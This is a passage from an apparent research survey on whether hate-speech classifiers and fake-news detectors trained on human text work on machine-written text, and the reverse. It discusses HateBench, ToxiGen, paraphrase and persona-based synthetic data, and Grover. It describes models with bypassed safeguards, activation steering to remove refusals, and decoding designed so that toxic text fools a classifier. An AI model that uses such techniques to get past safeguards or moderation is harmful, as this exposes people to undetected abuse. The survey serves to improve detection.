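The studies also disagree about text from models with bypassed safeguards. Shen and colleagues found that classifiers did about as well or slightly better on it; Moderation scored 0.814, against 0.798 with the safeguards in place. Becker and colleagues report a drop of at least 0.1 for every classifier. But they also report that BERT-HateXplain scored below 0.5 on text from models with their safeguards in place and 0.72 on all the text together. These results can't all be right, because an F1 score for two groups combined must lie between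 the scores for each group. Becker and colleagues may have reversed the labels somewhere, so the question is open until someone checks.

In the second part of the replication, Becker and colleagues gave the original prompts to the same six models and three others: GPT-5-nano, GPT-OSS 20B and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Of the 16,524 outputs, 5,054 were hateful and 5,571 were refusals. GPT-4, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS produced no hateful text. GPT-5-nano refused 1,521 times and gave 315 harmless answers. Mistral produced 1,253 hateful texts, the most of any model.

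This is good evidence that safeguards have improved, at least against these prompts. It can't show whether classifiers would catch hate from GPT-5-nano or GPT-OSS, because recall can't be measured without hateful texts. The only errors a classifier can make here are false alarms.

The appendix doesn't fill the gap, because it reports one score per classifier for all nine models pooled, such as 0.835 for Perspective and 0.824 for TweetHate. The hateful texts behind those scores came from GPT-3.5, Mistral and four older open models. The appendix also describes some hateful samples as coming from GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS, and the main text states that classifiers do worse on "GPT4 or GPT5", but the study's own counts rule out both claims. The study's evidence about hate from the three added models comes only from Mistral-7B, a small model first released in 2023.

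The labels are another weakness. Becker and colleagues could not label everything by hand, so they used GPT-5-mini, which agreed with people on 87.6% of 900 checked texts but on only 64% of those written by OPT. The best classifier on the new texts was omni-Moderation, the newer version of OpenAI's tool, which scored 0.891. Becker and colleagues suggest that it may have done best because OpenAI also developed GPT-5-mini.

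Other prompts do elicit hate from newer commercial models. In *PersonaHate*, 3.6% of the usable answers from GPT-4o-mini and 3.9% of those from Gemini 2.5 Flash were hateful, compared with 15% to 19% for the five open models. Those texts could be used for the missing test of recall. People would have to label them first, because the existing labels come from a vote of six automatic judges, two of which are moderation tools of the kind being tested.

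### Does authorship explain the gap?

The human comments and machine statements in HateBench differ in content as well as authorship. Every machine text answers a request to say something about a named group, and half the requests asked for something toxic, harmful or negative, so the texts are mostly plain praise or plain abuse. A YouTube or Reddit comment may be sarcastic, quote somebody else or make sense only as a reply. A classifier could do well on the machine texts by spotting a group's name near hostile words, and the word-replacement test suggests that some classifiers do roughly this.

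The labels also differ, because specialists labelled the machine texts while 11,143 crowd workers rated the human comments. Researchers combine the crowd workers' ratings into a severity score and must choose a cutoff to label a comment "hateful" or "not hateful". Disputed labels may also explain some of the variation in scores within the machine text. The specialists agreed least about texts from OPT and Dolly2, and, excluding GPT-4's texts, seven of the eight classifiers scored lowest on those two models' texts.

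Shen and colleagues offer a different explanation. On a two-dimensional map of the texts, the human comments are more scattered than the machine ones and partly overlap with them, which might be why classifiers built for human posts cope with machine text. But the map can't separate the effects of authorship and subject matter.

Results also depend heavily on the choice of human collection. *PersonaHate* compares classifiers and prompted language models on the HateBench texts and on three human collections. The table gives some of its F1 scores for the hateful class. HateXplain contains posts from Twitter and Gab, and Davidson contains tweets.

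| Classifier or prompted model | HateBench (machine) | HateXplain (human) | Davidson (human) | Measuring Hate Speech (human) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.855 | 0.797 | 0.760 | 0.562 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 0.827 | 0.717 | 0.908 | 0.688 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.892 | 0.793 | 0.804 | 0.701 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.890 | 0.816 | 0.781 | 0.658 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.871 | 0.875 | 0.699 | 0.480 |

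Gemini's scores on two human collections are almost 0.4 apart, while its scores on HateXplain and on the machine text are nearly the same. Cardiff-RoBERTa, which appears to be the same model as TweetHate, did better on human tweets than on machine text, though it may have seen those tweets in training. Most of the other detectors still did best on the machine text, so the direction of the HateBench result holds. The size of the difference depends heavily on which human collection is used for comparison, and Shen and colleagues used the one on which all three commercial models in the table do worst. That collection may be harder because it keeps its borderline comments, whereas the researchers removed everything labelled "offensive" from HateXplain and Davidson, which left clearer cases.

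A matched-pair experiment could isolate the effect of authorship. Researchers would take human comments, both hateful and harmless, and have a model reword each one without changing its target, claim or severity. Judges who didn't know whether a human or a model wrote each version would label both, and the researchers would keep only the pairs with matching labels. They would then run the same classifier, at the same threshold, on the human and machine versions.

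Suppose 1,000 hateful pairs passed the check, and the classifier flagged both versions in 700, neither in 150, only the human version in 110 and only the machine version in 40. Recall would then be 81% on human text and 74% on machine text. The harmless pairs would show whether the false alarm rate also differs between human and machine text. Adding a third version, reworded by a person, would show whether human rewording also lowers recall.

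Keeping severity constant between human and machine posts would be hard, because safety training makes models soften abuse. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) pairs human hate posts with machine rewrites that deliberately remove the hate, as training material for software that cleans up abusive text. Because both the author and the harm change within each pair, these pairs can't show whether detectors trained on human posts catch machine-written hate. A harm classifier trained on them might even learn to treat machine style as a sign that text is harmless.

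### Implied hostility

*Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to comparing human and machine text of similar bluntness. It covers implicit toxicity, which is hostility expressed through sarcasm, euphemism or insinuation instead of slurs. The table shows how much toxic text three of the paper's five classifiers missed. The third, text-davinci-003, is an older OpenAI language model prompted to act as a classifier.

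| Toxic text | Perspective missed | Moderation missed | text-davinci-003 missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets by people | 14% | 73% | 6% |
| Implicit hate by people on Twitter | 73% | 75% | 11% |
| Implicit toxicity by GPT-3 | 72% | 68% | 9% |
| Implicitly toxic replies by GPT-3.5 | 97% | 97% | 58% |

Perspective missed five times as much when people were indirect as when they were blunt. Replacing the indirect people with GPT-3 made almost no difference. These aren't matched pairs, but they suggest that bluntness matters far more to Perspective than authorship does. (Moderation missed most of the blunt tweets too, perhaps because much of what is offensive falls outside the categories it looks for.)

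The GPT-3.5 figures aren't directly comparable. The researchers asked for toxicity without overt abuse, and the texts are replies to provocative remarks, many of which have nothing to do with an identity group. The high miss rate could therefore come from the subject, the dialogue format or the request. In one reply, which Perspective gave a toxicity score of 3%, the model suggests that factory work taught children the value of effort during the Industrial Revolution. Human judges found 57% of the replies toxic, and the table counts only those. The figures still show that a 2023 model could write toxic text that the usual tools hardly ever caught. When prompted to judge such replies, GPT-3.5 itself recognized 69% of the toxic ones.

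Newer studies suggest that detectors are still weak at catching indirect hostility. Becker and colleagues cite SoftHateBench, a 2026 test made up of hostile arguments that stay within a platform's rules, where many systems that catch explicit hate fail. Performance can also drop when the topic changes. In *PersonaHate*, GPT-4o-mini's F1 on a collection about recent events was 0.855 for anti-Asian hate but 0.390 for hate related to mask-wearing.

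In *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, Gugg (2026) adapted safety benchmarks to fields such as finance and sport, and concluded that classifiers often underestimate harm in specialized language. However, the effect was strong and consistent for only one benchmark. On another, classifiers judged texts harmful slightly more often when they were adapted to two of the fields. Where classifiers judged fewer texts harmful, the adaptation could also have made the texts less harmful.

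In all these results, nobody had tailored the text to a particular classifier. Shen et al. and Becker et al. both found that people who alter machine-written hate to evade a classifier often succeed.

### Chatbot conversations

Companies also use harm classifiers to check what their own chatbots write. *Detectors for Safe and Reliable LLMs* (Achintalwar, Alvarado Garcia et al., 2024) describes IBM's attempt to do this with a set of small classifiers. Much of the training text was human-written and short, such as social media posts. The classifiers did poorly on long chatbot answers, and on intricate, evasive ones from heavily safety-trained models such as Llama 2. The classifier for implicit hate often flagged innocuous text with high confidence when IBM put it into an internal tool with over 25,000 users. The machine-written text in HateBench would not have exposed the problem with long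 answers, because half of the samples are 50 words or shorter.

Classifiers can fail just as badly on what people write to a chatbot, so machine authorship may not explain these failures. For *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 10,166 messages people sent to Vicuna, an open chatbot, in March and April 2023. About 7% were toxic. Perspective caught 2.7% of the toxic messages and OpenAI's Moderation caught 11.7%. People on social media tend to state their views outright, whereas people talking to a chatbot ask questions or give instructions, so a request for abusive text may contain no abuse itself.

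Part of Perspective's low recall comes from the threshold. Lin and colleagues used 0.7, as Google recommends, while the code that Shen and colleagues released uses 0.356 in some experiments. The threshold can't be the whole explanation, because Lin and colleagues' own classifiers also struggled. They trained the text model RoBERTa on each of six older collections, mostly of online comments and reviews, and the best version reached an F1 of 0.516 on the chatbot messages. Training on other messages to the same chatbot raised that to 0.721.

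## Do detectors trained on machine-written abuse work on human posts?

Lin and colleagues had labelled examples of abuse from the setting they wanted to monitor. Few developers do, so many use language models to write examples. A classifier trained only on this synthetic data usually does worse on human posts than one trained on human posts from the same source as the test posts. It can do better than one trained on human posts from a different source, partly because it flags more posts.

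### Why developers generate abuse

Hateful posts are a small share of what people write online, so finding them means reading a lot of harmless text. Casula and Tonelli (2025), in *On the Impact of Hate Speech Synthetic Data on Model Fairness*, also mention the psychological strain on people who label hate, and the loss of posts from old collections over time. Twitter's rules let researchers share only the ID numbers of tweets, so others must download the text again, and by then the user or the platform may have deleted it. Hui, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *ToxiCraft*, found that at least 40% of the hateful tweets in one collection from 2016 were no longer available.

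Human collections also cover some groups far better than others. According to *PersonaHate*, three groups account for 44.4% of the labelled cases in HateXplain, and the ten rarest groups together for 2.7%. Harmless mentions of a group can be scarce too. In one human collection, over 93% of the posts that mention Jewish people are toxic, so a classifier can learn to treat the group's name as a sign of toxicity. A developer who generates the text can ask for equal numbers of hateful and harmless statements about every group. Generating text is also cheap. The 791,283 texts in *PersonaHate* required about $120 in fees and 40 hours on a graphics processor, not counting the labelling.

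### ToxiGen

*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) is an early large collection of 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, generated with OpenAI's GPT-3. Half are toxic and half harmless, and 98.2% contain no slurs or swearing. The researchers gave GPT-3 example sentences about one group, and it generated another of the same kind. The toxic examples came from hate forums and Reddit, and the harmless ones from blogs and news articles. Where they had too few examples, the researchers added the best of GPT-3's own sentences.

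For 14,174 of the statements, they also used a toxicity classifier to steer the writing. At each step, the program scored a candidate word by combining two probabilities:

score = 0.5 · log *p*(word, according to GPT-3) + 0.5 · log *p*(wanted label, according to the classifier)

The program favoured sentences that the classifier would mislabel. When given toxic examples, it produced toxic sentences that the classifier was likely to label harmless, and when given harmless examples, it produced harmless sentences likely to cause false alarms.

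Hartvigsen and colleagues then trained existing toxicity classifiers further on this machine-written text and tested them on three human-written collections of mostly implicit abuse. Performance improved by 7% to 19%. This is good evidence that training on machine-written abuse can help a classifier detect human-written abuse, though the classifiers had already been trained to detect toxicity, and the examples used to generate the synthetic text included human writing.

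People checked a sample of the statements labeled toxic and judged 94.5% of them to be hate speech. GPT-3 readily continued toxic text, but later chat models are much less likely to.

### Training on paraphrased hate

Casula, Vecellio Salto and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into Qualitative Implications of Synthetic Data for Hate Speech Detection*, tested classifiers trained only on machine-written text. They started with Measuring Hate Speech, the set of human comments that HateBench uses for comparison, and counted 26% of the comments as hateful. They had three open chat models paraphrase about 30,000 of the comments and gave each paraphrase the label of its original. They then trained RoBERTa Large on the human comments and, separately, on each model's paraphrases.

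They tested every version on human-written text from three sources. The first was a held-out tenth of the original comments. The second, Multi-Domain Agreement, has 3,057 tweets about Black Lives Matter, Covid-19 and the 2020 US election, labelled for offensive language. The third, HateCheck, has 3,727 short sentences that researchers designed to expose weaknesses in hate-speech classifiers. The table gives macro F1, averaged over five training runs.

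| Training data | Original comments | Multi-Domain Agreement | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human comments | 0.811 | 0.507 | 0.386 |
| Paraphrases by Llama 2 Chat 7B | 0.769 | 0.675 | 0.603 |
| Paraphrases by Mistral 7B | 0.772 | 0.684 | 0.665 |
| Paraphrases by Mixtral 8x7B | 0.754 | 0.687 | 0.665 |

Training on paraphrases lowered scores by about 0.04 to 0.06 on the original source and raised them by far more on the other two sources. Two smaller classifiers, RoBERTa Base and DeBERTa Base, showed the same pattern.

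The paraphrases look like poor training material. Casula and colleagues showed 500 examples, three-quarters of them machine-written, to two people with experience of machine text. They identified the source correctly 88% of the time, compared with the 75% they would have scored by always answering "machine". The paraphrases were often recognizable by their stilted politeness, as when a crude demand to stop became "kindly halt this conduct". The raters in *ToxiGen*, by contrast, could have mistaken 90% of 792 machine sentences for human ones. In that study, GPT-3 continued examples of real posts rather than rewriting a post in a chatbot's usual style.

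The same two people then labelled 3,000 paraphrases, and almost half no longer matched the label of the original. Most of these had gone from hateful to harmless. Half of the original comments were hateful, so between half and nearly all of those must have lost their hate when paraphrased. A few went from harmless to hateful, when a model restated a sarcastic comment as if it were sincere. In 5% to 14% of cases, depending on the model, it refused or merely described the comment instead of paraphrasing it, and that output could still enter the training set with the label "hateful".

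Over a third of the examples also lost their reference to the original target group. References to gender, race and sexuality were lost most often. When a comment concerned several identities, the paraphrase mentioned only one or none more than half the time. Casula and colleagues also listed the ten words most closely tied to the "hateful" label for each type of target. The lists for the human-written comments were full of slurs and obscenities, while those for the paraphrases had no slurs and instead included words such as "individuals", "woman" and "homosexual".

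Safety training probably explains some of this softening, but Mistral and Mixtral, which officially have no built-in moderation, also softened hate. Models can also drop abusive words when they aren't asked to write abuse. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which models explaining toxic posts often left out the toxic expressions.

### Why the softened texts helped

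Casula and colleagues suggest that classifiers learn different shortcuts from the two kinds of training data. Researchers often collect hateful posts by searching for keywords, so a classifier trained on them may depend on particular slurs. The paraphrases contain few slurs, so a classifier trained on them has to rely on other features of the text. It performs slightly worse on the original comments, where slurs are a good indicator of hate, and better on posts where they aren't.

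Another possible explanation is that the classifier learned to flag mild posts generally, because many of the paraphrases were mild but still labelled "hateful". On a test set where the human-trained classifier misses many hateful posts, flagging more posts would raise macro F1 even if the classifier had learned nothing new about hate.

The published scores are enough to check part of this. Out of 1,000 comments, let *H* be the number that a classifier correctly flags, *C* the number that it correctly clears, and *E* its errors of both kinds. Then:

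F1 for hateful comments = 2*H* / (2*H* + *E*)

F1 for harmless comments = 2*C* / (2*C* + *E*)

*H* + *C* + *E* = 1,000

The human-trained classifier's F1 scores, 0.718 for hateful comments and 0.904 for the rest, imply that it correctly flagged about 182 of the 1,000 comments, correctly cleared 674 and misclassified 143. If about 257 of the comments are hateful, the same share as in the whole collection, it missed about 74 hateful comments and wrongly flagged about 69 others. By the same calculation, the classifier trained on Mixtral's paraphrases correctly flagged 221 comments, missed 36 and wrongly flagged 181. It therefore flagged about 40% of all comments, compared with 25% for the human-trained classifier. Its recall was higher (86% against 71%), but so was its false-positive rate (about 24% against 9%).

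Casula and colleagues also filtered the paraphrases, discarding any that a classifier trained on human comments labelled differently from the original. This removed nearly all the paraphrases of hateful comments, leaving training sets that were only 2% to 4% hateful. They also trained classifiers on human comments and paraphrases together. The next table gives the range across the three paraphrasing models, and the share flagged is calculated as above.

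| Training data | Share of original comments flagged | Original comments (macro F1) | Multi-Domain Agreement (macro F1) | HateCheck (macro F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human comments | 25% | 0.811 | 0.507 | 0.386 |
| All paraphrases | 36–40% | 0.754–0.772 | 0.675–0.687 | 0.603–0.665 |
| Filtered paraphrases | 26–28% | 0.802–0.808 | 0.525–0.539 | 0.346–0.371 |
| Human comments and all paraphrases | 27–28% | 0.809–0.812 | 0.583–0.593 | 0.558–0.619 |

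Filtering brought the flagging rate almost back to normal and removed nearly all the gain on the other two test sets. This supports the idea that the softened texts helped by making the classifier flag more, but doesn't prove it. A filter trained on human comments would also remove real but politely worded hate, and those examples could have been the most useful.

A general readiness to flag can't easily explain the results from mixed training data. Classifiers trained on human comments and unfiltered paraphrases flagged hardly more of the original comments than those trained on filtered paraphrases, yet they kept about four-fifths of the gain on HateCheck. HateCheck uses plain sentences such as "I hate" followed by the ordinary name of a group, while hateful comments in the original collection more often use slurs. Paraphrases that swap slurs for ordinary names would therefore prepare classifiers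 well for HateCheck, as the shortcut explanation predicts.

On Multi-Domain Agreement, the mixed data kept less than half of the gain, and scores rose roughly with the flagging rate. One reason may be that the dataset's labels cover all offensive language, so a classifier trained to find only hate scores higher when it flags more posts.

Macro F1 also depends on the balance of the test set, and about two-thirds of HateCheck's sentences are hateful. But balance can't fully explain the scores of the classifiers trained on paraphrases. Flagging posts at random never gives an expected macro F1 above about 0.5, whatever the share of hateful posts, and these classifiers scored well above that on both sets, so they could tell hateful posts from harmless ones to some extent. The classifier trained on human-written text might have done so too with a lower threshold.

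All this is inference from averaged scores, but a simple experiment would test it. Researchers could lower the human-trained classifier's threshold until it flagged 40% of the original comments, then run it on the other two sets. If it did as well there as the classifier trained with paraphrases, the paraphrases would have added no benefit beyond that of a lower threshold.

The false alarms would be a serious problem in practice. Suppose 10 posts in 1,000 were hateful and the error rates stayed the same. The human-trained classifier would catch about seven of them and wrongly flag about 90 harmless posts. The one trained on Mixtral's paraphrases would catch eight or nine and wrongly flag about 240. If the second classifier has learned to associate "homosexual" or "woman" with hate, many of its false alarms could be harmless posts about minorities, the kind of error *ToxiGen* was meant to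 prevent.

### A narrow range of insults

Removing a model's tendency to refuse doesn't make its abuse realistic. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, altered the internal activations of Llama 3, Qwen3 and Cogito models so that they would write toxic text. The models rewrote neutral sentences and negative film reviews to be toxic. The researchers then used the pairs to train BART, a text-to-text model, to rewrite toxic text politely.

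This study trained models to rewrite toxic text, not detect it, so the results are only indirect evidence about detectors. Its score combines the rewrite's politeness, fluency and faithfulness to the original meaning. BART scored 0.481 on human-written toxic text after training on human-written examples, and between 0.322 and 0.459 after training on synthetic ones.

Pletenev and colleagues blame a lack of variety in the synthetic data. The human training data had 390 different insults, and the synthetic sets had between 293 and 386. Qwen3 32B used one obscenity 15,413 times, while the most common one in the human data appeared 6,080 times. Often the models just inserted an obscenity into a friendly or neutral sentence, such as a promise to vote for somebody.

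The researchers' own figures don't fit that explanation very well. The synthetic set with the fewest insults, 293, led to a score of 0.451, among the best for synthetic data, while the one with 386, almost as many as the human set, led to only 0.338. The source of the sentences made a much bigger difference. Every set made from film reviews did worse than every set made from neutral sentences, and the researchers note that adding abuse to an already negative review often distorted its meaning. A small stock of insults may still be a problem for a detector, which could learn to look for one swear word, but the researchers didn't train a detector to test this.

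### Simple edits often work as well

If synthetic data helps mainly by adding variety, a developer may not need a language model to generate it. Casula and Tonelli started with 1,000 posts from Measuring Hate Speech and added about 30,000 synthetic ones. Some came from language models, including Llama 3.1 8B and the older T5. Others came from Easy Data Augmentation, which replaces words with synonyms and inserts, swaps or deletes words at random. The researchers trained DeBERTa on each mixture. The table shows some of the results. The HateCheck column gives the range across seven target groups.

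| Added to the 1,000 human posts | Macro F1 on other posts from the same collection | F1 for the hateful class on HateCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.773 | 0.10–0.25 |
| Random word edits | 0.799 | 0.40–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, shown three posts and told which group to write about | 0.801 | 0.20–0.43 |
| T5, shown three posts | 0.798 | 0.14–0.29 |

Every T5 text of this kind that the annotators sampled was nonsense, yet adding the T5 texts improved macro F1 on the original collection about as much as adding Llama's much more realistic posts. Some of that improvement must come from something other than learning about hate. Class balance is one possible cause, since half of the T5 texts were labelled "hateful", compared with about a quarter of the human posts. Nonsense helped less on HateCheck, where the random edits beat every language model for every group. The random edits may work because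 they keep the original abuse, including slurs, while preventing the classifier from relying on exact wording.

In *ToxiGAN*, Li, Fillies and Paschke (2026) tested how well synthetic posts replace human ones in training data. They used four collections of human posts, from Twitter, Gab, Reddit and Discord, kept half of the training data, and filled the gap with toxic text from various sources. RoBERTa averaged a macro F1 of 0.552 when trained on the half without replacements, and 0.576 when the missing human posts were put back. Adding text from GPT-4o to the half raised the score only to 0.556, and adding text from GPT-4.1 nano lowered it to 0.543. Adding randomly edited posts gave 0.564, and adding posts translated into German and back gave 0.563.

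Li and colleagues suspect that safety training made the models' abuse too mild. Their best result, 0.573, fits this explanation. It came from their own method, in which small neural networks learned to write abuse from real toxic posts, and a language model supplied only neutral sentences for the networks to move away from. But GPT-4.1 nano is the smallest version of GPT-4.1, and their Llama model had just one billion parameters, so the cause could also be that the models were weak. Mistral 7B, which has lighter safeguards, reached 0.565 when given five real examples, which is better than GPT-4o but no better than an old paraphrasing program.

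A generator fine-tuned on human-written hate can still produce poor training data for a detector. In *LLM-Based Synthetic Datasets*, Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz (2024) fine-tuned Curie, a version of GPT-3, on six collections of human-written text and had it write about 40,000 toxic texts for each. They kept only the texts that a classifier trained on the human data labeled as toxic with high confidence. For one collection of tweets, this filter removed 96% of the texts. A classifier trained only on the synthetic texts for that collection had a macro F1 of 0.46, compared with 0.92 for one trained on human data.

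Adding the synthetic texts to the human ones did not improve detection of hate speech, but it slightly improved detection of condescending language, raising macro F1 from 0.718 to 0.731. The researchers think OpenAI's safeguards interfered less with condescension because it isn't overtly hateful. That may also be why ToxiGen, which contains almost no slurs, was so useful. Models seem better at producing subtle abuse than overt abuse, and collections of human posts tend to lack the subtle kind.

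### How much human data is needed?

The best recent results come from increasing the variety of synthetic data, not just the amount. To get variety, *PersonaHate* used GPT-4o to infer the attitudes of people behind real posts on a notoriously hateful message board. Eight models then wrote as 1,285 such personas and 1,000 ordinary ones. GPT-4o-mini's texts varied more when it wrote as a persona than when it was asked directly. The models produced hate 21.3% of the time with the message-board personas and 6.8% with the ordinary ones.

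DeBERTa, trained on 67,452 of these texts, averaged an F1 of 77.5% for the hateful class on four test sets, three of them human-written. That is close to the 78.5% average of Cardiff-RoBERTa, which was trained on human posts, possibly including one of the test sets. Training on synthetic data also raised the average of LFTW, a classifier already trained on human examples, from 75.2% to 78.1%. The researchers used HateXplain, one of the human-written test sets, to decide how many automatic judges must agree before a text counts as hateful, so that test isn't fully independent.

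That training set contained no human posts, but human posts shaped the personas, and the judges included moderation tools that depend on human judgments. The choice of generator also limits how much usable data a developer can produce. Llama 3.1 8B gave a usable answer to 99.2% of the requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.1% and Claude 3 Haiku to 12.3%. As commercial models refuse more requests, synthetic hate will come mostly from open models, and a classifier may learn patterns specific to their text.

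Hui and colleagues make the strongest claim about how few human posts are needed to train a detector. They gave GPT-4 between 50 and 200 human posts from each of four collections and had it write 1,000 more. On one collection, BERT's macro F1 rose from 0.624 with 50 human posts to 0.890 with 200, higher than the 0.860 it scored with the full human training set. On tweets about the 2020 election, it reached only 0.703, compared with 0.740 for human data.

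Some of these figures may be unreliable. On a third collection, BERT scored 0.152 with 50 human posts, lower than it would by calling every post harmful (about 0.18) or every post harmless (about 0.44). Either that classifier or the measure has a problem, so the steep rise from 50 to 200 posts may be misleading. Hui and colleagues also warn that GPT-4's training data may have included the first collection.

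Better evidence that the benefit of synthetic examples levels off comes from outside abuse detection. Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2026), in *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, had Llama 3 70B write training examples in 11 languages, including Welsh, Telugu and Swahili, after seeing ten human examples. With very little data, synthetic examples were about as useful as human ones. Adding more human examples kept improving the classifiers, but adding more synthetic ones soon stopped helping, which the researchers attributed to the lower variety of the synthetic text. Smaller models trained on the synthetic text often beat Llama 3 70B itself, especially in languages with few resources.

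Those tasks were sentiment, topic, intent and sarcasm, which don't trigger refusals. Abuse in such languages could be harder to generate, because a model must have learned the local slurs and not refuse to use them. In Schmidhuber and Kruschwitz's German test, adding synthetic text to a balanced set of human posts cut a multilingual classifier's macro F1 from 0.81 to 0.55. The test was flawed, though, because 75 of the 609 test posts were also in the training data.

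Whether synthetic text is added to human data or replaces it makes a large difference. *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (2025) kept the size of the training set fixed and replaced human examples with machine-written ones in tasks unrelated to abuse. Performance fell as the machine-written share grew, and replacing even 10% increased the error. When Casula and colleagues kept all 30,000 human comments and added synthetic paraphrases, performance stayed the same on the original source and improved on other sources.

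A developer with thousands of labelled human posts from a platform therefore gains little on that platform by adding synthetic ones, and shouldn't replace any human posts with them. Synthetic data is more useful to developers who have only a few hundred posts, or whose posts leave out certain groups or subtler kinds of abuse. Even then, random word edits are worth trying first. None of these studies establishes a minimum amount of human training data, and the figure of 200 posts is too uncertain to rely on.

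Classifiers have to be tested on human posts in any case, because their false-alarm rate among real users can't be measured without them. Estimating a proportion to within five percentage points takes about 385 examples, by the standard formula that *PersonaHate* uses for its own checks. Measuring recall that precisely therefore takes about 385 hateful posts. If one post in a hundred is hateful, finding that many would mean reading about 38,500 randomly chosen posts.

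## Do fake-news detectors transfer between human and machine writing?

Hate is usually recognizable from the words of a post, but a false news story can read exactly like a true one, so a detector given only the text can easily learn to rely on a shortcut such as machine style. In the most thorough experiment on this problem, detectors trained only on human-written news could also tell true from false in news written by ChatGPT, but detectors trained only on ChatGPT's news did badly on human-written news. That experiment used celebrity gossip and a 2023 model, and a later experiment with other machine-written text found almost no transfer in either direction.

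### When "fake" meant "machine-written"

*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) introduced Grover, a language model that writes news articles from details such as a website, a date and a headline ("Link Found Between Vaccines and Autism"). Crowd workers rated the trustworthiness of human-written propaganda at 2.19 out of 3 and Grover's versions of it at 2.42. Grover was also the best detector of its own articles, with 92% accuracy compared with 73% for the best other detector.

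The researchers called this task detecting "neural fake news", but they labelled the articles "human" or "machine". Grover generated the machine articles from the headlines and other details of ordinary news stories from April 2019, and nobody checked which of its statements were true.

The detector probably relied on a trace of nucleus sampling, which kept Grover from choosing the improbable tokens that people occasionally use. If people chose tokens at the rates Grover predicts, a human article of *n* tokens would have a *p*^*n* chance of staying entirely within the set Grover could choose from, where *p* is the sampling threshold. For 500 tokens and a threshold of 0.96, that is about one in 700 million. An article with no improbable tokens is therefore almost certainly Grover's. But an accurate report by Grover would carry the same trace, so it can't show that a story is false.

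Zellers and colleagues acknowledged that machines can also write truthful news, and their own collection included sites that fill in templates with financial data. Even so, some researchers used detectors built to tell machine writing from human writing to identify fake news, according to *Prompt-Induced Linguistic Fingerprints for LLM-Generated Fake News Detection* (2025).

### True and false statements by the same model

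Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, raised the objection early and tested it. They imagined two writers using Grover to extend a news story, an honest one who keeps only its true suggestions and a liar who keeps only its false ones. To simulate this, they gave Grover CNN articles with a question about each and had it add a short answer. People discarded the 29% of answers that made no sense and labelled the rest true or false.

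A detector built from Grover and trained on such examples distinguished true answers from false ones with 71% accuracy, compared with 51% for always guessing the more common label. Part of that accuracy came from answer length. False answers tended to be longer because a single false statement made the whole answer count as false, and a simple classifier using only length scored 56%. On false answers of ten words or fewer, the detector's accuracy fell to 62%. When people wrote the true answers instead of Grover, the same kind of detector reached 83%. In another test, it detected with 95% accuracy whether a human-written article ended with a single machine-written sentence.

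Style therefore predicted who wrote a sentence far better than whether it was true. A volunteer who judged about 100 of the answers without looking anything up did almost as well as the detector, with an F1 of 0.68 against 0.71. A second volunteer, who could consult other sources, reached 0.84. Two people are too few for a reliable comparison, but the second volunteer's higher score is what one would expect if the evidence lies outside the text.

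Schuster and colleagues also reversed statements in *New York Times* articles by deleting the word "not" in some places and adding it where a language model rated it plausible. The detector was right 53% of the time when an article had two such changes and 65% when it had ten. This is weaker evidence about machine writing, since people had written nearly every word. The labels are also doubtful, because human readers judged many altered articles genuine, and in 40% of those the added negation hadn't changed the meaning.

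### Accurate news that detectors call fake

In 2023, Su, Zhuo and colleagues studied how fake-news detectors classify accurate stories that a machine has reworded. They used two collections of human-written news, GossipCop (celebrity stories) and PolitiFact (politics), and added fake articles that ChatGPT had based on human-written ones.

Ten detectors, the base and large versions of five text models, were trained on the celebrity news. All the real articles in training were written by humans, as were half the fake ones, and ChatGPT wrote the other half. The large version of RoBERTa was right about 80.91% of the human-written real articles, 77.97% of the human-written fake ones and 99.88% of the machine-written fake ones. But it was right about only 24.24% of the accurate articles that ChatGPT had paraphrased, and called the rest fake, so its 99.88% score is not good evidence that it can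 detect machine-written lies. The other nine detectors did somewhat better on the paraphrased articles, with scores of up to 58%.

The paraphrases seem to have been faithful. A program that compares meanings scored their average similarity to the originals at 0.95 out of 1. Two of the researchers also compared 100 pairs from each collection and rated the paraphrases and originals about equally readable and authentic, though they weren't independent judges and didn't check each fact. Still, a few slips in paraphrasing couldn't explain why a detector flagged three-quarters of the articles.

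To see what the detectors might have picked up, the researchers used a standard toolkit for news to measure features of style, complexity, bias, emotion, moral language and references to time, then compared the groups in pairs with a statistical test. Of the 48 features they list for celebrity news, human-written fakes differed significantly from human-written real news on about a dozen, whereas machine-written fakes differed from that real news on nearly all. A detector trained to separate fake from real news would therefore have many more signs of ChatGPT's involvement to rely on than signs of human lying.

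The direction of some differences is uncertain. In the list, ChatGPT's fakes are longer than the human articles, but Su, Cardie and Nakov report that the fakes in the same collection were shorter. Some of the signs may have been reversed, though that wouldn't affect the number of features that differ.

The researchers trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted features, with and without the features that distinguished human fakes from machine fakes. Removing these features lowered its recall on machine-written fakes from 95.79% to 86.51% and raised it on human-written fakes from 47.33% to 53.89%. The classifier also became worse at recognising human-written real news, and its overall accuracy fell from 74.33% to 70.86%. Some bias remained, perhaps because features that show no difference individually can still distinguish human from machine writing in combination.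 The experiment can't show that RoBERTa used the same features, since it learns its own.

Adding ChatGPT's paraphrases of accurate news to the training data worked much better. RoBERTa's accuracy on machine-written real news rose from 24.24% to 90.70%, and its recall on human-written fakes from 77.97% to 84.46%. All ten detectors improved on both groups of celebrity news. On political news, only one detector got worse at catching human-written fakes, by 3.09 percentage points, or three articles out of 97.

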